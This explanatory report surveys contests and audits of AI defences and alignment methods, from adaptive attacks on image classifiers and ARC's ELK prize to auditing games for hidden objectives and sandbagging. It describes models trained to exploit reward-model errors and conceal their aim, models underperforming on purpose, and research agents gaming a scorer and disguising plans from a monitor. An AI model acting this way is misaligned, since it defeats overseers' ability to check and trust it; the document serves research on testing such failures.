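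## What have contests in machine learning and alignment shown?

Researchers have tried several parts of the cryptographers' procedure on AI systems. The longest record comes from image recognition, where designers spent years testing their own defences and other researchers kept breaking them.

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give wrong answers by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

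The standard way to make an adversarial image requires a copy of the classifier. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, undoes any change beyond an agreed limit, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. For the small colour photographs that many researchers use, a common limit is 8 levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

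By 2018 many teams had published defences that seemed to withstand this attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the classifier without offering a proof. They found the same weakness in seven of the nine defences, and defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. The table shows how often four of the defended classifiers still labelled attacked pictures correctly.

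| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture, for example from pieces of clean ones | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar but more typical one | 46% | 9% |

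The defences had passed their designers' tests because they made the gradient useless without removing the classifier's mistakes. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 into six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves these digits unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. The designers tried an attack adapted to this encoding, but it was too weak, and they took its failure as a sign of security. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and the attack worked again. They attacked defences that used randomness by averaging the gradient over many random choices. The designers of random resizing had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

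By its designers' own figures, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different classifier. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can do and should never do worse, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. Anyone could have made this check without inventing a better attack.

Two of the nine defences held up. Both used adversarial training, in which the designers repeatedly make adversarial examples and train the classifier to label them correctly. The better one labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 30% for thermometer encoding, which combined its own method with adversarial training. The other defence's designers had claimed only about 16%, and the attackers measured 15%.

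Designers then improved their tests. By 2020 they tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all 13 defences they examined. They had chosen the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defence they had picked. The designers of 12 of the defences agreed that the attacks worked.

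The new attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only known techniques. Some designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't reliably indicate whether the classifier would be fooled, so even a perfect search could have failed. One defence, published in 2020, deliberately hid the gradient, two years after Athalye and his co-authors had shown why that doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences and that attackers have to adapt their attacks to each defence by hand.

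All 22 papers in the two studies had passed peer review at major conferences, and 20 of the methods they described later failed at least partly. By comparison, attackers have broken about a quarter of the post-quantum designs that were still unbroken after NIST's first round. Conference reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is interesting and sound, and seldom have time to attack what it describes. Newer defences for language models have done little better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although the papers proposing most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

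### A prize for an unbroken classifier

The obvious remedy was to have other people attack the defences. In 2017 the NIPS conference held a contest with separate entries for attack and defence. The organisers ran every attack against every defence (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). They scored each defence by how many pictures it labelled correctly and each attack by how often it fooled a defence. This made the scores comparable, but attackers could not study a particular defence and then design an attack for it. A defence that combined random resizing with adversarial training came second among 107 defence teams. A few months later, Athalye and his co-authors reduced the accuracy of random resizing to zero, though they tested it without the adversarial training.

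A later contest was meant to give attackers full access. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) chose a task that anyone can do, telling a bird from a bicycle. A defender would submit a classifier that answered "bird" or "bicycle" or abstained. It could abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary pictures and had to label the rest correctly. An attacker could then submit any picture, however heavily altered. A picture would break the defence if every human judge agreed on what it showed and the classifier confidently gave the other answer.

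The plan resembled a cipher contest. Defenders had to publish their programs and trained classifiers. A review board would pick the most promising defences every few weeks and put a small prize on breaking each one. The organisers would publish all the attackers' pictures weekly, and every new defence had to withstand all the earlier pictures. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days. The organisers had also chosen a very narrow task, which settled what counted as a break.

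To check that the task was possible, the organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. An ordinary classifier was 92% accurate when the pictures were rotated and shifted, but only 2% and 4% accurate against the two attacks that altered pixels. In December 2019, fifteen months after the warm-up opened, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% against all three. In April 2020 the organisers announced on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, nobody changed the project's files after September 2020, and the full contest does not appear to have opened.

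The warm-up is therefore no evidence that anyone can build such a classifier. Brown and colleagues had expected entries to do well against the three known attacks and fail against others. The warm-up does show that an organiser may have to prepare a lot before attacks can begin. NIST could publish the AES candidates and rely on researchers who already knew how to attack ciphers, whereas the organisers here first needed a task, a set of pictures, human judges and an entry worth attacking.

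### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, who helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest, later founded ARC. In early 2022, ARC ran a contest on how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows, even when they can't check the answer. ARC calls this alignment problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the problem with ARC's example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and reward the AI whenever the diamond seems safe. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, people will still reward the AI. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but nothing in its training encourages it to reveal this. ARC therefore wants to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as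 "Is the diamond still there?"

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training as long as the people who supply the training answers are right. A direct translator finds out what the AI knows and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as the answer. If the people ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats the mistake.

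ARC looks for a solution by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker then describes a situation, consistent with everything the builder has specified, in which the method would produce a human simulator. The builder changes the method, and they continue. For example:

1. The builder has an expert plan some of the thefts used in training. She knows where the diamond really is, so she can give the right answer even when people at the camera would be fooled.
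2. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to predict what the expert would think. It would then be wrong about any trick that is too clever for her.
3. The builder adds a penalty for complicated reporters. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating that one fact should be simpler than simulating a human mind.
4. The breaker supposes that the AI represents the vault atom by atom. Finding the diamond in that description could then be more complicated than simulating a person, and the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

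The breaker needs only one such situation, however unlikely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concedes that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". ARC wanted a method it could think of no counterexample to, because a very capable AI might find weaknesses people would consider far-fetched.

To win the basic prize of $5,000, an entrant had to propose a method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published. ARC offered $50,000 for a method it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several entrants submitted the same idea, ARC could publish a counterexample that all later entries also had to survive. This rule takes little effort to apply and keeps people from submitting ideas that have already failed.

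ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The average full prize was about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. The winning proposals therefore either needed a new counterexample to refute them or helped in some other way, and the problem remained open. ARC later published a paper on a separate mathematical question that had become central to its work on ELK.

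The judges grouped similar proposals and published counterexamples to them. Some entrants hoped to identify the direct translator by whether its answers depend on the AI's internal state, since a human simulator might need only the camera picture. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would find plausible. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the AI knows. ARC had already listed a counterexample that covered this, so it gave the best of these entries only honourable mentions.

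In this contest, ARC set the problem, found the counterexamples and awarded the prizes. It told entrants that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion. Outsiders can follow the reasoning in a counterexample, but they can't test it by running it on a computer, as they can with an attack on a cipher. A critic who thinks the situation in a counterexample is too far-fetched to matter can't prove it. The builder and breaker method is better at exposing gaps in early ideas than at showing that an idea is sound, because a proposal's survival shows only that the breaker didn't think of a counterexample.

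Besides finding a solution, ARC wanted to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, describes the contest as mostly a way to find people to hire. The ELK contest attracted far more entries than the earlier AI Alignment Prize, whose subject was vaguer. That prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good work on alignment in general. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time they had to spend running it. No alignment contest has offered an honour comparable to writing a national standard.

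### Failures that later models outgrew

In 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so such tasks might reveal problems that would grow with the technology. Entrants tried out their tasks on public models, and the organisers then tested them on private models from several laboratories. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each, but none met the standard for a first or second prize (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

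In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. It first sees ten worked examples in which all the good bets won and all the bad ones lost. It then gets a bet that paid off despite terrible odds. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its result instead of its odds.

Within months, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on larger models from Google, the largest trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they report that performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six others, including hindsight neglect, it fell at first and then rose again in the largest model. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered every hindsight-neglect question correctly.

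The contest's measurements were accurate for the models it tested but a poor guide to the next generation. An attack on Rijndael published in 2000 still works today because the cipher has not changed. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so a failure may disappear without anyone working on it, and a method that passed its tests on one model may fail on the next. An alignment contest that lasted four years, as NIST's usually do, could end with results about models that nobody uses any more.

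### Searching for a planted flaw

Judges of an alignment method usually have no correct answer to check its results against, because nobody knows for certain what a model has learned to pursue. Researchers can get around this by training a test model to have a known flaw, then seeing whether people who haven't been told what the flaw is can find it.

Anthropic did this in an exercise that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One group trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the scoring was mistaken. The group invented 52 such mistakes, including higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. The model then began to exploit even mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. The group also trained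 it not to reveal its objective when asked.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

Because the trainers had planted the objective, the judges could check each team's answer against what the trainers had done, much as a cipher contest can check whether an attack recovers the key. The result suggests that outside reviewers need more than the ability to chat with a model. But there was only one model, and the fourth team may have differed from the others in skill as well as access. The flaw was also easier to find than a natural one might be, because the training data contained documents describing the mistakes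 the model had learned to exploit. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident would not come with such documents.

A flaw is harder to find if the people who plant it are also trying to defeat the search. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game of this kind, in which the flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The blue team's tests of the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that read the models' internal state looked more promising, but the red team had ways to counter them too.

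The blue team was more successful at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Further training, even on a single correct answer, restored the sandbagging models' full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Detection and removal therefore needed different tests, though a contest might treat them as rival methods.

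### Automated and human researchers on the same tests

The closest thing so far to a contest between alignment methods is a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared training methods proposed by AI agents with methods proposed by people on ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and revealing private information. For each failure, they chose a small open model that showed it and three to five public benchmarks that measure it.

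They scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three results multiplied together, so a method that closes 60%, 40% and 20% of the gap scores about 36%. A method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero. Methods were also rejected if they made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

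For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret from them. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short description of its method, and could not change that description after seeing the score.

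The best methods reduced all ten failures, and for every failure the top-scoring method also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untreated models in nearly all of the longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. An organiser who relies on a single test may therefore reward a method that works only on that test.

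The human entrants were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the ability checks. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the human entrants. New groups of agents given a human idea to start from did no better than groups that chose their own direction.

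Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. Each person submitted a plan without seeing a score, while the agents saw the scores of roughly 150 methods for each failure. The best of so many scores is also partly luck. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random measurement error, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. The hidden benchmark and the audits reduce this problem, but they do not show how the people would have done with the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

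The study gave rival methods common tests and a separate scorer, which the designers of image defences had lacked. But nobody did the equivalent of cryptanalysis, which would have meant studying how a winning method worked and then looking for situations in which it would fail. The automated auditor looked for the bad behaviour in general, so its results are closer to the tests that designers ran on image defences before 2018 than to the attacks that defeated those defences. The scores show which methods did best on these tests, much as NIST's tables showed which ciphers were fastest, but they are weaker evidence of which methods would survive a determined opponent.

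The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, an agent had copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported was among the 39. But the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

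In a further experiment, the researchers used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. The audit covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues have not tested whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

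## How could an alignment competition be designed?

Anthropic's study of automated researchers ranked alignment methods by their test scores, but nobody then tried to defeat the top-scoring methods. Several people have suggested contests in which participants would try to do this.

### Tournaments and bounties

The most detailed plan comes from a participant in an online discussion of alignment. People would sign up as builders, breakers or judges, and the tournament would run as follows:

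1. The organiser assigns a builder, a breaker and a judge to each match.
2. The builder proposes a way to make a safe AI system, and the breaker tries to show that it would fail. The judge moderates, preferably in an anonymous written exchange.
3. Each judge watches several matches, then ranks the builders against one another and does the same for the breakers.
4. The organiser combines the rankings and sends the best builders and breakers to the next round. Those at the top after the last round win prizes.

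A good builder might rank low only because they faced a strong opponent. To prevent this, a judge could watch two builders each face the same two breakers.

The proposer had struggled to get criticism of their own ideas. They had offered $1,000 to anyone who changed their mind, but nobody took up the offer. They blamed the low status of breakers, the people who try to refute proposals. They argued that whoever solves alignment will be famous, while someone who refutes a proposal annoys its author and earns little credit, because most people expected it to fail anyway. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had built much of his reputation on refuting proposals, and that computer security has public rankings that reward breakers.

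A critic warned that the breakers might run out of ideas and the organiser might mistake this for success. The proposer suggested letting breakers describe a possible failure in vague terms. That would bring in more warnings, but the judges would have to decide which to believe. ARC's judges had trouble with this even when the counterexamples were specific.

The participant who defended breakers preferred bounties. An organiser would offer a reward for breaking each proposal and keep raising it. A large unclaimed reward would suggest that the proposal might work. The tournament's proposer liked the idea of a public list showing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken.

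An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a proposal is sound if a serious attempt to break it costs too much to be worthwhile. An attacker who works only for money will try if the bounty, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the attempt. The attack on HAWK took about $100,000 of computing. Such an attacker would not spend that much to win a $50,000 bounty, even if certain of success, but would do so for $1 million if the chance of success were better than 10%.

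The same participant worried that descriptions of alignment proposals and their weaknesses, collected in one place, might help people build dangerous systems, and wanted to remove such details before publication. Cipher contests rarely face this problem because nobody yet relies on the candidates. An attack on an alignment method might work against models already in use, so an organiser would need to tell the models' developers before publishing it, as Anthropic did with HAWK's designers.

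In a quick 2022 study, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered a much larger prize of $100 million. The researcher, who had spent about 16 hours on the question and called the results very preliminary, guessed that a reasonably successful contest would attract 175,000 hours of research. That works out to about $570 an hour, or $1.1 million for a full working year. Salaries would buy the same hours for less, although a prize costs little if nobody wins it.

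The study's more useful advice is to set a question where entrants know what a winning answer must do. The approval of five alignment researchers is too vague a target, so Rethink Priorities favoured engineering problems over theory. It also warned that a badly chosen question could damage the field's reputation or encourage outsiders to make AI systems more capable instead of safer.

### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

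A contest could also examine a developer's safety case for a particular system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

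These reviews are mainly internal. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines call for several senior managers to examine each case, any of whom could veto the training run. OpenAI invited public feedback on the guidelines, which is different from publishing a particular case and inviting people to refute it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be far better than existing practice if fully applied.

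A developer can't easily publish everything in a safety case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had therefore pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

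In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

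OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

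Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims. This resembles cryptanalysis in that the developer has to commit to something that evidence could refute. For example, one documented attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that a model never attempts it, while finding no attempts would be weaker evidence that the claim is true.

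In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Readers must also trust the evaluators' account of evidence they can't see themselves, as they had to trust the five experts who examined Skipjack. METR's right to criticise removals reduces this problem but does not let anyone repeat its work.

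Embedded evaluation and open attack could complement each other. A developer could publish the claims and reasoning of its safety case and let anyone attack its methods on openly available models. Evaluators inside the company could then check whether the confidential evidence supports the claims. No company has proposed this combination in full.

### The organiser's choices

Nobody has published complete rules for an alignment competition. Unless a source is cited, the suggestions below are inferences from contests that cryptographers and AI researchers have held.

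The call should ask for training methods that anyone can rerun. Each submission would include the program, the training data, instructions for applying the method to several open models that the organiser supplies, and a statement of what attackers may see and change. The tournament's proposer suspected that many disputes about alignment are really about what future systems will be able to do, so the call should also specify which capabilities to assume. Oversight protocols with formal claims need a separate track. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement*, a Canadian call for research proposals, lists suitable problems. One is to prove that the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs an exponential-time algorithm, or to find a counterexample.

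The competition should target a particular failure, such as a model hiding an ability, because nobody can yet test for alignment in general. The threshold for passing has to specify who chooses the tests. If a method passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, the organiser can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs chosen the same way. This is little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who searches for the worst input. The call for proposals should therefore also specify how much computing power and time attackers get, and a method should pass only if they fail within those limits.

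Outsiders should be able to compute any measure the organiser uses. On December 1, 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross a capability threshold. It wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist conceded that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders can't verify those OpenAI has published. An organiser who used perplexity figures could face a dispute like the one over Kyber-512.

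To test methods that detect flaws, the organiser needs hidden models, some with planted flaws and some without. Five models would be too few, because a team that guesses at random has a one in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly. If 69 teams guessed, about two would get a perfect score. With 12 models, the chance that any of the 69 would do so is less than 2%. Several independent groups should plant the flaws, because entrants might learn to recognise one group's habits. After each round, the organiser should publish the models and replace them.

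Some planted flaws may be impossible to find. According to the CIFAR call, a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger, may be undetectable until that trigger appears. Researchers have built provably undetectable backdoors for networks with a special mathematical structure. If every entry failed on such a model, the organiser could not tell which was best. A contest should therefore include some flaws that existing methods find easily, others that they find only sometimes, and a few that nobody has found.

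Most attacks will succeed only partly. The organiser can adapt Bernstein's rule and divide an attack's cost by its probability of success. A $1,000 attack that works once in 50 attempts costs $50,000 per success. The organiser should publish that figure and the access the attacker needed, since an attack through ordinary conversation is more worrying than one that requires changing the model. A break on a small model should earn credit as a warning, but it shouldn't eliminate a candidate unless it also works on the larger models.

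Designers will want to repair their methods after a partial break. Every change should restart the count of days a method has gone unbroken. The organiser could automatically rerun all earlier attacks on the revised version, then allow a minimum period for new ones. It should do the same when a method is applied to a new model, even if the designers change nothing.

An alignment competition has less reason to choose a single winner than the AES competition had, because two computers must use the same cipher to communicate, while companies can train their models differently. Several winners would let developers combine methods. The organiser would need to test each combination, since it can't tell from separate scores whether two methods fail in the same cases. It should also be free to choose no winner, as NIST was for SHA-3.

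The organisers will probably need to pay the attackers. If three teams attacked each of 14 candidates, and each team received $100,000 of computing per candidate, the total would be $4.2 million before salaries. AI companies could contribute to a common fund, but they should not pick the attackers or pay them directly. Anthropic accepts part of this principle in its own programme, where evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. A fixed fee would make it worthwhile to examine a candidate that turns out to be sound, and a bonus for each break would give attackers a reason to keep looking.

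### How long could it take?

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. The table applies that rate to the AES and SHA-3 contests and to two points in the post-quantum contest, assuming that systems can do one-hour tasks when submissions close.

| Period of review | Months | Doublings | Task length at the end |
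|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum, first round | 14 | 3.5 | 11 hours |
| AES, to selection | 28 | 7 | 128 hours, or about three working weeks |
| Post-quantum, to the end of 2020 | 37 | 9.25 | About 610 hours, or 15 working weeks |
| SHA-3, to selection | 48 | 12 | 4,096 hours, or about two working years |

Task length measures what a system can accomplish, and nobody knows how that relates to the difficulty of making it pursue the right goals, so these figures do not mean that alignment would become 128 times harder during a contest as long as the one for AES. A system could handle much longer tasks without becoming better at deceiving its supervisors, or it could learn to recognise tests after only one doubling. The trend may also change. If the doubling time were seven months, the AES period would contain four doublings and the SHA-3 period about seven.

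The calculation implies that developers would have moved on to very different models by the end of such a contest, so measured success rates might no longer apply, as happened with the Inverse Scaling Prize. Attackers' tools would also improve, so a method that survived the first year would face stronger attacks in the second.

Shortening the contest has a drawback too, since more flawed methods may survive it. In the post-quantum contest, 25% of the designs that survived 14 months of review later failed, compared with only about 5% of those that survived 37 months. Alignment methods may fail at quite different rates, but the organiser still has to choose between reaching a verdict too soon and reaching one about outdated models.

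*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as giving about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If progress is that fast, a contest that takes 28 months to choose a winner could finish too late to affect the systems that matter most.

A rolling contest would avoid a single long wait. Rethink Priorities considered cycles of about six months, and the tournament's proposer suggested one every quarter. At the institute's rate, task length grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months and 1.7 in three. The organiser could add new test models and publish provisional results in each cycle, while keeping older entries open to attack for years. Developers would then get early warnings without having to treat a few months of withstanding attacks as proof of safety.

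### Who could run it?

NIST has the most experience running such contests, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates AI models for the US government. However, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry concerns that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier systems properly. CAISI would also have to help train and pay the attackers, whereas NIST could rely on experienced outsiders for its cipher contests.

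The UK AI Security Institute has an alignment research team, and its Alignment Project funds outside researchers. CIFAR is a partner in that project, and its call covers 11 fields, from complexity theory to red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Such a fund could pay for attacks on entries with little change to its purpose. Choosing winners would be a bigger change, because a grant-maker supports promising ideas without having to certify that they work. The institute has published its own work on debate, so it would need outside judges for entries on debate.

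A third possibility is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body without government oversight. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its planned work includes supporting outside tests of models before release, setting rules for incident reports and accrediting auditors. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

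SAFA could give attackers access to models that a government might struggle to obtain. But its founders would be judging methods they had developed or wanted to use, and some people in the industry fear that it would exclude competitors, especially developers of open models. The field is also small. The people under discussion as scientific advisers include Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Both helped to develop debate.

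It would therefore be better for a public body to write the rules, hold the hidden test models and announce the results, with companies supplying models and computing. This would depend on the companies' goodwill unless the law required them to cooperate. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and Hashim and colleagues note that the governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. Until a law requires companies to cooperate, an organiser can promise attackers access only to open models and to whatever the companies choose to share.
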